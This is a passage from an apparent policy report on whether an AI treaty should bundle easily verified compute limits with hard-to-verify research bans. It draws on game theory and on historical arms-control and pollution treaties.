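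Those cut-offs come from invented payoffs and a rule that one alarm permanently ends the whole agreement. A temporary or partial response would do less harm after a false alarm, but it would also deter cheating less.

### When pooling helps, and when it changes nothing

The Norland–Estmark game is about enforcement linkage. Giovanni Maggi's 2016 survey of issue linkage distinguishes this from negotiation linkage and from participation linkage, which uses one issue to pressure countries to join an agreement on another.

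The theory began with the study of companies. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, asked when competing in several markets helps companies keep prices high. A company that secretly cuts its price in one market may face a price war in all of them, just as Estmark may lose its chip deal for breaking its research promise.

Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, gives an example. Two companies sell the same product, and each can take the whole market for one period by undercutting the other. They can keep prices high only if their discount factor, δ, is at least 0.5. In a second market, where they discount the future more heavily (by δ² a period), δ must be at least 0.707. If they punish cheating in either market by ending cooperation in both, 0.618 is enough. Linkage therefore helps when δ is between 0.618 and 0.707. The combined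 punishment is too small below that range, and above it the companies can keep prices high in both markets without linkage.

Linking two identical markets changes nothing in the basic version of this model. Either both can sustain high prices alone or neither can, so there is never spare punishment in one to cover a shortfall in the other. *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation* (Spagnolo 2001) applies the same logic to governments and calls the spare punishment "slack enforcing power". In the Norland–Estmark example, the chip clause has 3 to spare (5 − 2) and the research clause is 1 short (4 − 3). If the chip clause were worth 2.5 a period, it would have only 0.5 to spare, too little to cover the shortfall, so the link would fail.

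The spare punishment also has to apply to the party that needs deterring. *Estimating the Potential Effect of Multi-Market Contact on the Intensity of Competition* (Eizenberg, Shilian and Blanga, 2021) examines two companies that lead the Israeli markets for both packaged hummus and instant coffee. It finds that contact across the two markets could raise prices only slightly. One likely reason is that linking markets supports high prices most when one company is less tempted to cheat in hummus and the other in coffee. If Estmark is the more tempted party on both chips and research, Norland's self-restraint doesn't give Estmark any more to lose. Most earlier studies, including work on airlines, did find that contact across markets raises prices, but all of this evidence is about commercial rivals.

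### Does the link create new enforcement?

In the worked example, supporting the research clause doesn't weaken the chip clause as long as no alarm goes off. That is partly because each promise is all-or-nothing. Governments usually choose how far to cooperate, and then supporting one policy can reduce cooperation on the other. If the two policies are unrelated, Limão finds that linking them only moves enforcement from one to the other. For example, countries might get stricter environmental rules in return for higher tariffs. The 2005 journal version, *Trade Policy, Cross-Border Externalities and Lobbies*, specifies that cooperation falls on the policy that was easier to enforce alone.

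For AI, this suggests that Norland and Estmark might have to allow more chips to support the research clause. A strict chip limit creates a strong temptation to cheat, and deterring that cheating requires some of the available punishment, which leaves less to deter secret research.

Spagnolo finds that linkage can create new enforcement when cooperation on one issue can partly substitute for cooperation on the other. Losing cooperation on both at once then hurts more than the two separate losses combined, and a party that cheats on both gains less than the two separate gains combined.

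Chips and algorithms probably work the other way round, because their effects multiply. If Estmark starts with one unit of effective computing, secretly doubling its chips adds one unit, and so does doubling the efficiency of its algorithms. Doing both gives it four units, a gain of three rather than two. The earlier argument for putting these clauses in one text was that better algorithms weaken a computing limit, but the same connection also makes cheating on both more tempting.

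In Spagnolo's model, the risk of double cheating isn't by itself a reason to separate the clauses, since governments have to deter it either way. He makes an exception where a government can hand each issue to a separate, independent agency so that nobody can order both violations at once. This is hard to imagine for chips and AI research, which one national security ministry could easily control. More importantly, his model assumes that each country can see what the other has done, but neither can see whether the other is complying with the research clause.

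### One clean signal and one noisy one

Thomas, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, comes closest to the problem of bundling. He links a market in which companies can observe cheating perfectly to one in which they can't. In the second market, customers sometimes buy nothing, so a company that makes no sales can't tell whether demand has vanished or its rival has secretly undercut it.

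He finds three main outcomes:

1. If the companies can already cooperate to some degree in both markets separately, linking the clean market to the noisy one adds nothing. Harsher punishment after an alarm would simply make innocent bad luck more expensive.
2. If they can't cooperate in the noisy market alone, linkage can help as long as demand vanishes no more than half the time.
3. If demand vanishes more than half the time, the companies may still be able to deter cheating by linking the markets, but it isn't worth doing. The false alarms cost them more in the clean market than they gain in the noisy one.

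Norland is in a worse position than the companies in Thomas's model. A company always notices when it has made no sales, so cheating always raises an alarm. Norland would get false alarms and also miss real violations.

Linking several noisy promises makes the whole package even more vulnerable. Thomas gives an example of two markets that each have a 25% chance of a false alarm. If the companies treat the markets separately, cooperation has a 6% chance of ending in both. If an alarm in either market ends cooperation in both, the chance rises to 44%. Norland and Estmark would face similar odds if they tied their chip inspections to two noisy promises, one on research and one on military use, and let an alarm about either end the whole deal. Thomas and Willig (2006), in *The risk of contagion from multimarket contact*, call this danger "contagion".

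Thomas also identifies a use for linkage when both markets are moderately noisy. The companies can respond mildly to an alarm in one market and harshly to alarms in both. This deters cheating in the less noisy market, because a false alarm in the other could trigger the harsh response. The deterrent fails when false alarms are very rare, because a cheating company can then be fairly sure of setting off only one alarm, which it can blame on bad luck. Chip counts are probably too accurate for this method to work well, but it might suit a research clause and a military clause that both rely on patchy intelligence.

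### Would Norland carry out the threat?

The model implies that if the link works, Estmark never cheats, so every alarm is false. Norland can work this out. If it acts on an alarm, it ends a valuable inspection system to punish a breach that it believes didn't happen. But if Norland ignores the alarm, Estmark learns that it can cheat safely.

Both states would have a strong reason to restore the chip inspections soon after ending them. Limão acknowledges that governments may not carry out such a threat, although he doesn't expect this to change the nature of his results. But it could matter a lot for Norland and Estmark. If they restored the chip clause immediately, Estmark would lose only the research clause after an alarm, and that loss isn't enough to stop it from cheating. If they left the chip clause suspended for one period, Estmark would lose a total of 5.5 after an alarm, and the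 research promise would need a 73% chance of detection instead of 50%.

In *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1994), George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy studied employers that combine a formal contract, based on results a court can check, with an informal promise, such as a bonus for good judgement. An employer pays the bonus because it would lose its employees' trust if it didn't. But if the formal contract works well enough alone, the employer has little to lose by breaking its promise, and the promise can stop being credible. In other circumstances, the contract and the promise can succeed together where neither would alone.

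Better chip verification could therefore have opposite effects on the research clause. It makes the clause less risky for Estmark to accept, because inspectors learn fewer of its secrets. But it also makes a separate chip treaty easier to sign after a quarrel, which makes the threat to end inspections less believable. Norland could try to solve this by linking the research clause to something it would be more willing to withdraw, such as chip sales.

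### Measuring one task can weaken another

A verified clause can also make an unverifiable one harder to keep. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) explains why an employer may prefer to pay a fixed wage even when it can measure performance well and its employees respond strongly to bonuses.

Their reasoning is about how employees divide time between tasks. A teacher can help pupils prepare for a test or teach them to think for themselves. If the teacher's pay depends only on test scores, only extra hours of test preparation earn money. A larger bonus then draws more hours away from teaching pupils to think, which nobody measures. The school may do better with a fixed salary, which gives the teacher no financial reason to favour either task.

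An AI safety agreement could create the same problem inside a company. Suppose a developer has 100 safety researchers, who spend half their time on standard tests and half looking for dangers that nobody has thought of. Suppose also that both kinds of work matter, so safety is the product of the two amounts. Safety starts at 50 × 50, or 2,500. If an agreement rewards the company only for the standard tests, it might shift its researchers' time to an 80/20 split, which lowers safety to 80 × 20, or 1,600. The measured work would rise by 60% while safety fell by 36%.

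Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument is strongest when the two tasks compete for the same time, and weaker when one task helps with the other. For example, running a required test may teach researchers where to look for new dangers. A company that had done almost no safety work might also improve, even if it cared only about its score.

A limit on chips can displace effort in a similar way, although the theory was written about employees. Once Estmark can't expand its data centres, it can spend the money on researchers instead. Better algorithms would also become one of the few remaining ways to get a more capable model. The chip clause would then increase g, Estmark's gain from breaking the research clause, while the link increased its potential loss. In the example, if g rose from 4 to 5, Norland would need a 63% chance of detecting a breach.

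A strict enough limit on chips could slow algorithmic work rather than encourage it, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. But a team can do some useful research with only a few dozen chips, so Estmark would probably keep enough for at least part of this work.

### How a fixed compute limit loosens

As algorithms improve, developers can train more capable models without breaking a fixed limit on training computation. The table shows the effect on the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues if algorithms became three or six times as efficient every year. The last row uses the same H100 speed as the earlier examples.

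| | 3 times a year | 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement after one year | 3 times | 6 times |
| Improvement after two years | 9 times | 36 times |
| Limit needed after two years to stay as strict as 10^24 FLOP was at the start | About 1.1 × 10^23 | About 2.8 × 10^22 |
| H100s needed to reach that lower limit in a month | About 110 | About 27 |

If the parties kept lowering the limit to match progress, inspectors would soon have to find illegal runs on about 110 chips, or even 27, although the methods in the RAND survey may already miss a run on 1,000. If the parties left the limit at 10^24 FLOP, it would remain easier to check but would restrict capability less each year. Either way, if the research clause fails, it weakens the compute limit that was supposed to support it.

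How fast this happens is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. At the central estimate, algorithms would become about 8 times as efficient over two years, but the interval implies a range of about 3 to 28 times.

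Three times a year is close to their central estimate, while six is slightly above their range. The faster rate may still be worth planning for, because their data end in 2023 and AI systems now do more of the research. A successful research ban or a shortage of chips for experiments would lower the rate.

Using one average also has problems. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, not how well they write software or plan an attack. Their measure also misses improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools or to reason for longer before it answers, so a limit on training computation could weaken faster than their estimate suggests. But some algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large runs, so a small secret project might gain less than the average.

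The loosening would also weaken the link. If the chip clause restricts Norland's models less each year, Estmark has less to lose when an alarm ends it. Suppose the clause's value to Estmark falls from 5 a period to 3. The research promise then needs a 67% chance of detection to be credible, instead of 50%. If the value falls below 3 and the temptation to cheat on chips stays the same, Estmark does better by breaking both promises. Updating the limit could preserve the chip clause's value, but only while inspectors can still detect the smaller runs.

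### Why leave a checkable term open?

Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, argue that when parties can't verify some aspects of performance, they may do better to leave other, verifiable aspects open as well, rather than write down everything they can check and rely on trust only for the rest. "Verifiable" here has the economists' meaning of provable in court.

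An open term, which leaves an amount to one party's discretion, gives that party something to withdraw when it sees a breach it can't prove. Suppose a treaty requires Norland to sell Estmark 10,000 chips a month. Norland's spies find a banned research team in Estmark, but Norland can't reveal how it knows. If Norland stops the sales, a tribunal may find Norland in breach and Estmark innocent. If the treaty instead lets Norland choose how many chips to sell each month, Norland can cut sales to 2,000 and wait for Estmark to disband the team.

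Estmark takes a risk by accepting such a term, because Norland could cut sales to keep the chips for itself and claim that it suspects secret research. Discretion works best if both states expect to keep trading, since Norland would then lose future business by inventing excuses. It is much less useful in the last months before a treaty expires.

The chip declarations would make a poor open term. If Norland could choose how many sites to declare, Estmark would lose the reliable chip count that makes the package valuable. Chip sales, technical help and access to commercial models would be better, because either side can vary them without reducing what the other's inspectors can see.

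The result also matters less for states that enforce their own agreements. Norland could stop the sales without winning a court case, whatever the treaty required. An open term would still help Norland avoid the diplomatic damage of appearing to breach the treaty, and might make allies less likely to side with Estmark.

### Do the assumptions fit states and AI companies?

The repeated game describes rival states better than AI companies in some respects and worse in others. The entries below are judgements.

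| Assumption | Rival states | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| The same parties will keep dealing with each other | Usually true | Less certain, since companies can fail, merge or fall behind |
| Nobody else will enforce the promise | Mostly true | Partly true, since courts enforce some contracts and regulators may step in |
| Both parties see the same alarm | Often false, because intelligence stays secret | Possible if an independent evaluator publishes its findings |
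| An injured party can withdraw something valuable | True of inspections and chip sales | Doubtful, unless the companies share research or have all agreed to slow down |
| Outsiders can't undermine the deal | Doubtful if third countries have enough chips | Doubtful, since a new competitor can ignore the promise |
| One breach brings only a temporary gain | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Both parties need to see the alarm so that they understand why cooperation has stopped. If Norland stops honoring the chip clause because of secret intelligence, an innocent Estmark may see an unprovoked breach and retaliate. Embedded evaluators could help companies avoid this. If METR published evidence that Anthropic had broken a promise to slow down, Anthropic and its competitors would read the same report. No comparable evaluator exists for an undeclared government laboratory.

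Companies have a harder time punishing cheating. OpenAI has no chip inspectors for Anthropic to expel. If both had agreed to limit the pace of development, either could respond to cheating by speeding up again. This is much like a price war between companies that had agreed to keep prices high, and it raises the same legal question. Competition law generally forbids companies from agreeing to restrict what they produce, which is one reason Amodei says some of the coordination he wants would need government support.

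Third parties can increase the punishment. *Linkage Politics* extends the repeated game so that other players can punish a cheat and a broken promise at home can end cooperation abroad. If three of Norland's allies would also stop selling chipmaking equipment to Estmark over its research breach, W would be larger than Norland could make it alone. Third parties can also make W smaller. If a third country trained powerful models with no restrictions, Estmark would benefit less from Norland's restraint and have less reason to preserve it.

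### When one breach could settle the race

The condition for keeping a promise assumes that Norland can respond after Estmark cheats and that Estmark will mind the response. That may not be true if a successful breach gives Estmark a lasting lead. The banned research might, for example, produce an AI system that greatly speeds up all of Estmark's later research. Losing access to Norland's data centres would then matter little to Estmark.

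Let r be the probability that one period of cheating gives Estmark a lasting lead, and let L be the value of the lead to Estmark on top of its other payoffs. The condition becomes

g + r · L ≤ (q − f) · δ · W

If the lead is worth 40 and there are no false alarms, the linked deal can't hold once r exceeds 10%, even if Norland detects every breach, because Estmark's expected gain is then more than the 8 it could lose. If Norland detects 75% of breaches, r can be no higher than 5%.

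The link weakens if both states expect the race to end soon, even if neither is cheating. Limão includes in δ the probability that the parties will still be dealing with each other in the next period. Suppose Estmark sees a 30% chance each period that someone will win the race decisively and make the agreement worthless, so its δ falls from 0.5 to 0.35. The chip clause still holds on its own, since Estmark would gain 2 by cheating and lose about 2.7. But if it broke both promises in the linked deal, it would gain 6 and lose only about 4.3.

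Norland's remaining option is to stop a breach before it succeeds. If Estmark's secret project needs six months to produce a lasting lead, Norland could still act on a reliable warning in the third month, but a warning in the seventh would come too late. Threatening to end chip inspections does not make the warning come any earlier.

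## What happened when earlier treaties combined or separated the two?

Earlier negotiators often faced both promises they could check and promises they couldn't. When they dropped the uncheckable promise or moved it to a separate text, the checkable one usually held, but the activity they couldn't check often continued undetected. Putting both in one agreement didn't make the uncheckable promise reliable either. The clearest success was a shipping treaty requiring tankers to carry equipment that gave their captains less reason to pollute.

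### The test ban that left out underground tests

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. Other countries could detect tests in the open air because fallout drifts across borders. An underground test shows up mainly as a tremor, and seismologists at the time couldn't always tell a bomb from an earthquake, so someone had to visit the site to settle a doubtful case.

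Washington wanted inspection visits, and Moscow regarded most of them as spying. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* and the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official American account, show how both sides' positions on annual inspections changed.

| Date | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | Inspections still required | None |
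| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Inspections still required for a full ban | None |

A misunderstanding made the talks harder. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had discussed the number of inspections informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviets came away believing that he had offered two to four. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, only two of which had to be in areas without earthquakes. When Nikita Khrushchev wrote to accept the supposed offer, John F. Kennedy had to tell him that the United States had not made it.

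Suppose, for illustration, that Soviet territory produced 70 suspicious tremors a year, and that inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a bomb test. Three inspections would have a 4% chance of exposing a single secret test, and seven would have a 10% chance. If the Soviet Union carried out ten secret tests, the chance of exposing at least one would be 37% with three inspections and 68% with seven. Seven inspections would therefore have been much more likely to expose a large programme, but neither number would have been likely to expose a single test.

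Scientists could not determine which of those odds was good enough. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so a compromise at five would not necessarily have produced a full ban.

By July 1963 Khrushchev had withdrawn even his offer of two or three inspections. He told the American delegation that its promise not to spy was like a cat promising to eat the mice in a room but leave the bacon (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). The negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which needed no inspections, and finished it in ten days.

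The Limited Test Ban Treaty allows underground tests unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. The ban therefore still covers the part of an underground test that neighbours might detect. The Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* explains that the drafters also banned peaceful nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, because they were hard to distinguish from weapons tests without extra controls. This made the ban easier to check than one that exempted peaceful explosions.

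Verification may not have been the real obstacle to a full ban. American military leaders wanted to continue testing, and Kennedy won their support for the partial treaty by promising an extensive underground programme. The Soviet side may not have been serious about banning underground tests either. Carl Kaysen, a member of the American delegation, recalled that after he arrived in Moscow he phoned Soviet geophysicists he knew and got no answer. The lack of inspections may therefore have been a convenient reason to avoid a ban that powerful people on both sides didn't want.

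The treaty stopped its signatories from testing in the air, but it did not slow their testing overall. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 508 tests by the three original signatories in the ten years from 1953 to 1962 and 566 in the ten from 1964 to 1973. The earlier period includes both the pause that began in 1958 and the rush of tests that followed it. The United States and the Soviet Union together conducted 568 tests up to the end of 1963 and 1,177 afterwards.

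These counts don't measure the size or military value of the tests. The treaty did achieve its main practical aim of reducing fallout, although France and China, which hadn't signed, continued testing above ground until 1974 and 1980 respectively. But Kimball and Boese say the treaty's success also relieved public pressure for a complete ban, because the most visible and alarming tests had ended. Negotiators didn't complete a comprehensive treaty until 1996, and it still hasn't entered into force.

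If Norland and Estmark dropped their research clause, they might similarly find the rest much easier to sign. They should then expect the research to continue, perhaps with more money and less public attention.

### Biological weapons without inspectors

Governments originally discussed chemical and biological weapons together, but in 1968 Britain proposed separating them. Armies considered chemical weapons useful, so states were unlikely to give them up without inspections. Biological weapons seemed harder to control on a battlefield, and Richard Nixon renounced them for the United States in 1969. The Soviet Union initially opposed the split but accepted it in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

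Countries could sometimes notice an unusual outbreak of disease in another country, but they had little chance of learning what was happening inside its laboratories, since researchers use much of the same equipment for vaccines and weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention nevertheless banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but provided no inspectors. A state that suspected a violation could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the other permanent members could veto any action.

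Negotiators accepted this partly because they thought a country would gain little by cheating. In the Norland–Estmark game, they put g, the gain from breaking the promise, so low that even a small chance of detection might be enough to deter it. The Soviet leadership evidently disagreed, because it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. An accidental release of anthrax from a military facility in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't establish it. Wasil and colleagues note that defectors eventually exposed the programme. The defectors did so in 1989 and 1992, and Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

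The anthrax outbreak shows that a warning sign can raise suspicions without resolving them. Moscow offered an innocent explanation, and the convention gave nobody the right to go and test it. The programme continued for more than a decade afterwards.

States later tried to add the missing verification by negotiating a protocol with declarations and visits to laboratories. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. The United States objected that the proposed measures wouldn't catch determined cheats and would expose American companies' secrets and defensive research. Daley also cites disputes over export controls, and argues that the physical nature of biotechnology made all these political problems harder.

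The agreement on chemical weapons took longer to reach but was much stronger. The 1972 convention obliged its members to keep negotiating about these weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993. It created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects factories, supervises the destruction of stockpiles and investigates alleged use. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, and by July 2023 they had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents.

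Even the Chemical Weapons Convention depends partly on honest declarations. Syria joined in 2013 and said it was giving up its chemical weapons, but OPCW investigators later found that its forces had used them. The other members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021. Inspections didn't guarantee compliance, but they gave other governments findings to act on, whereas under the biological convention governments had to rely on rumours and defectors.

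Splitting the two subjects was arguably reasonable. If they had stayed together, the dispute over laboratories might have delayed the chemical treaty even longer, or negotiators might have accepted a weak ban on both. Because they were separate, the chemical treaty could include inspectors once states were ready to accept them.

But separation also removed a possible source of pressure. A state could get inspections of chemical factories without accepting inspections of biological laboratories. Bundling might have encouraged states to accept one in exchange for the other, but inspectors could still have seen a laboratory's commercial secrets. Bundling probably wouldn't have deterred the Soviet Union from violating the agreement, since Moscow had little reason to expect its rivals to prove a violation.

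### SALT I and the warheads it didn't count

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I Interim Agreement, which limited their long-range missile launchers for five years. Satellites could photograph missile silos and the shipyards that built missile submarines. The two sides agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them. Baker describes the agreement as one of the treaties that states verified with satellites, and presumably spies, without inspecting each other's weapons.

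Satellites couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried, and by then engineers had learned to fit several to one missile and send each to a different target. The agreement limited launchers but not warheads, so a missile with ten warheads counted the same as a missile with one.

The United States had tried a different approach in 1970, when it proposed a ban on testing and deploying multiple warheads, with on-site inspections. The Soviet Union proposed banning production and deployment but not testing, with no inspections. The American proposal favored the United States, which had already tested the technology, because a ban on further tests would have left the Soviet Union behind. The Soviet proposal would have let the Soviet Union catch up through testing, while production by either side would have been hard to detect by satellite.

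The American figures show how much the launcher count missed. By the late 1970s the United States had put Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, in 550 silos, and Poseidon missiles, usually with about ten warheads each, in 496 submarine launch tubes. Those 1,046 launchers could hold roughly 6,600 warheads (550 × 3 + 496 × 10). The missiles they replaced could each attack only one target. The Soviet Union began deploying its own missiles with multiple warheads in the mid-1970s.

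SALT I did not cause this growth, because the United States had begun deploying missiles with multiple warheads two years before the agreement. Both governments might have built even more launchers without it. The agreement also required little of either side, since the American land-based force had stopped growing, the Soviet Union could finish the silos it was already building, and both could add submarine missiles. High compliance with such an agreement is weak evidence that the same method could enforce a painful limit.

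Later negotiators chose a better proxy. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified by the United States, counted a missile as having multiple warheads if its type had been tested with them, and each side could watch the other's tests with radar and other equipment. Even then, SALT II would have let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads rise by 40% by 1985, and the total number of nuclear weapons by 50–70%. START I went further in 1991 by assigning a number of warheads to each missile type and allowing inspectors to open some missiles to check that they carried no more than that number.

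Better algorithms weaken a limit on chips much as extra warheads weakened the limit on launchers. Warheads were physical objects, though, so inspectors could count them once Moscow accepted inspections. Inspectors have no comparable way to count the algorithms a secret team has invented, so the eventual solution to the missile problem applies only partly to AI.

### Promises beside START I

START I cut the American and Soviet long-range nuclear arsenals and used far more intrusive verification than SALT had. Wasil and colleagues describe routine inspections, short-notice visits to suspect sites, and inspectors who stayed outside certain facilities day and night to check every vehicle large enough to carry a weapon limited by the treaty.

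Sea-launched cruise missiles didn't fit this system. Ships carried both nuclear and conventional versions, which looked much the same from outside. Inspectors would have needed access to the ships to tell them apart, and the US Navy refused to say which of its ships carried nuclear weapons. Getting access was probably a bigger obstacle than detecting the warheads. In 1989 American and Soviet scientists took a radiation detector aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava* and detected the nuclear warhead of a cruise missile in its launch tube. But that demonstration involved only one missile on one ship, and the Soviets had agreed to it.

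The negotiators left long-range nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles out of START I's limits. Instead, each government declared separately that it would announce its planned deployments every year and deploy no more than 880 of these missiles. The declarations were politically binding, so breaking them would damage a government's reputation but wouldn't violate a treaty. Inspectors had no right to check them.

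The ceiling soon became moot. On 27 September 1991, two months after the leaders signed START I, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would remove nuclear cruise missiles and other short-range, or "tactical", nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. It would also bring home and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later, whereas START I had taken nine years to negotiate. Yeltsin extended the Soviet measures in January 1992. These promises are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

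The initiatives were quick because they involved no shared text or inspections. Each government also had its own reasons to act. The Soviet Union was collapsing, and Bush wanted Moscow to gather its smaller weapons under central control before new governments or criminals could take them. With the Cold War ending, the United States had little use for nuclear artillery in Germany.

The United States completed its withdrawals by mid-1992. Moscow removed weapons from the other Soviet republics and later said it had greatly reduced its stock, but other governments couldn't confirm the totals. American officials eventually accused Russia of breaking some of its promises. They had no agreed baseline for measuring the reductions and no inspectors to send.

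These disputes did not interrupt START I's inspections, which continued until the treaty expired in December 2009. The promises on tactical weapons were separate from the treaty. If they had been part of it, American officials might have had a legal case against Russia, but they might also have felt obliged to hold up the parts of the treaty that were working until Russia answered.

MacCarthy and Schonander's "parallel" approach to AI resembles the 1991 initiatives, though they don't base it on those initiatives. The comparison suggests that such an approach can produce large, rapid changes when both governments already want them.

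### Section T of the Iran nuclear deal

The Iran deal of July 2015 put closely verified limits and a barely verifiable ban in one text. In return for relief from sanctions, Iran agreed not to enrich uranium above 3.67% for 15 years and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. For the first ten years, it would use no more than 5,060 centrifuges to enrich uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could count the centrifuges, weigh the uranium and continuously monitor the level of enrichment.

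A separate part of the deal, Section T, banned activities that could help Iran design a nuclear weapon. They included:

- using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices
- developing systems that set off explosives at several points at once, as some bomb designs require
- developing certain high-speed cameras and other equipment for measuring explosions
- developing explosively driven sources of neutrons, which can start a nuclear chain reaction

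Some parts of the section were easier to check than others. Inspectors could at least look for a special camera or a building equipped for explosives tests, and Iran could use some of this equipment for civilian purposes if the parties approved and monitored it. But a computer model could be stored on an ordinary office computer. Under the deal, the IAEA's procedure for requesting access to a suspicious undeclared site could take up to 24 days, long enough to delete a file or carry away a laptop.

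The drafters had good reason to include the ban anyway. Iran had worked on weapon design in a secret project called the Amad Plan. An exiled opposition group exposed some of Iran's nuclear sites in 2002, and Wasil and colleagues describe the inspections, sanctions and negotiations that followed. The explicit ban on modelling a nuclear explosion meant that a government that discovered such a model would not have to prove that Iran intended to build a bomb.

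In September 2017 the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, told Reuters that the agency's tools for checking Section T were limited. Iran had promised declarations or access for other parts of the deal, but he saw no such promise in Section T. Russia argued that checking the section wasn't the agency's job, while the United States and others disagreed. Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the UN, accused some countries of trying to shield Iran from inspections and said that without inspections the deal was "an empty promise". Later that autumn, the IAEA began listing Section T among the commitments it was monitoring, although this gave inspectors no new way to find a computer model.

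This is close to the contagion that critics of bundling fear. Haley used the weakness of one section to attack the whole agreement while the IAEA was reporting that Iran was keeping to its enrichment limits. An observer could agree with her about the computer models and still value the centrifuge counts.

Section T doesn't appear to have brought down the deal. Donald Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018. Wasil and colleagues report that his administration complained about weak nuclear restrictions, ballistic missiles and Iran's role in regional conflicts, and that some critics feared Iran could still invest secretly in its programme. Iran continued to observe the limits at first but began to exceed them in 2019, as American sanctions increased. Inspectors could measure those breaches precisely, but they couldn't determine with similar confidence whether Iran had obeyed the ban on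 modelling.

The deal therefore offers some support for both sides. It shows that parties can sign and implement verified limits alongside a promise that inspectors can hardly check, but also that an opponent can use that promise to attack the rest of the deal. The drafters of an AI agreement could at least avoid the argument over who should check each clause by settling it before signature.

### Oil tankers under two kinds of rule

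The best evidence comes from oil pollution, because one treaty applied both a hard-to-check rule and an easy-to-check rule to the same ships. *Regime design matters* (Mitchell 1994) compares how well tanker owners and operators complied with each.

Until the 1950s, tankers routinely washed their empty cargo tanks with seawater, filled some of them with more seawater for stability, and emptied the oily mixture into the ocean before reaching port. An average tanker discharged about 400 tons of oil on a voyage, according to Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*. Governments set limits on these discharges, which they carried into the MARPOL shipping treaty:

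- Close to a coast, a discharge must leave no visible oil on the water.
- Farther out, a ship may discharge no more than 60 litres of oil per mile.
- On each voyage without cargo, the total must not exceed 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity.

For a tanker that can carry 100,000 tons, the last rule allows less than 7 tons. Tankers could meet it without new equipment by letting the oil float to the top of the tanks and keeping it on board.

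Enforcement was much harder. Captains had to record their own discharges in a logbook, so a violation would appear there only if the captain admitted it. Aircraft and naval patrols could watch only a small part of the sea. Inspectors could sometimes catch a ship that arrived to load oil with suspiciously clean tanks, but only in oil-exporting countries, which had less reason to inspect.

MARPOL also required equipment. Many tankers had to have either separate tanks for the seawater, so that it never mixed with oil, or a system for washing the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of water. Newer large tankers needed both. An inspector in any port could see whether the equipment was there. Owners also couldn't buy or convert a tanker without involving a shipbuilder, an insurer and a classification society (which certifies that ships are fit to sail), and all three would notice if the equipment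 was missing.

The results were very different:

| | Discharge limits | Equipment rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who could notice a breach | Patrols, or inspectors in oil-exporting ports | Builders, insurers, certifiers and inspectors in any port |
| Evidence of compliance | In the 1970s, oil companies' tankers discharged about 3 times the eventual limit and independent tankers about 30 times | By the end of 1991, 94–98% of large tankers had the required equipment |
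| Later evidence | American scientific studies assumed that 50% of tankers were breaking the total limit in 1981, and 15–20% in 1989 | Industry experts assumed that all tankers complied |
| Typical consequence of a breach | A small fine, if anyone proved it | Possible detention in port, at a cost of about $20,000 a day |

The 1970s figures call for some caution because oil companies collected them, between 1972 and 1977, and the total limit took legal effect only in 1978. The surveys then stopped, but oil slicks, dead seabirds and admissions by shipping companies' representatives suggest that violations remained common.

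The economic incentives favored the opposite pattern. Governments adopted the discharge limits unanimously and the industry preferred them, while several major shipping countries opposed the equipment rules. Separate seawater tanks added about $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, with no commercial benefit to the owner. Careful handling of waste oil, by contrast, could save as much as $17,000 a voyage.

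Those savings went mainly to whoever owned the cargo. Independent operators, who controlled two-thirds of the fleet, were paid for the oil they loaded, whether or not they delivered all of it, so they had little financial reason to save it. The oil companies did, and they cut their discharges as the price of oil rose, before the total limit became law. Mitchell therefore gives the discharge limits little credit for the improvement.

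He also checks whether owners installed the equipment for commercial reasons. Washing with crude oil saved money, and among older tankers whose owners could choose, 89% had that system and 36% had separate tanks. The main evidence for the treaty's influence is therefore the separate tanks, which owners had good reason to avoid. More than 98% of the tankers required to have them did. The United States had pushed for the rule, but it bought less than 20% of the world's imported oil, so owners who only wanted access to American ports wouldn't have needed to equip nearly every ship.

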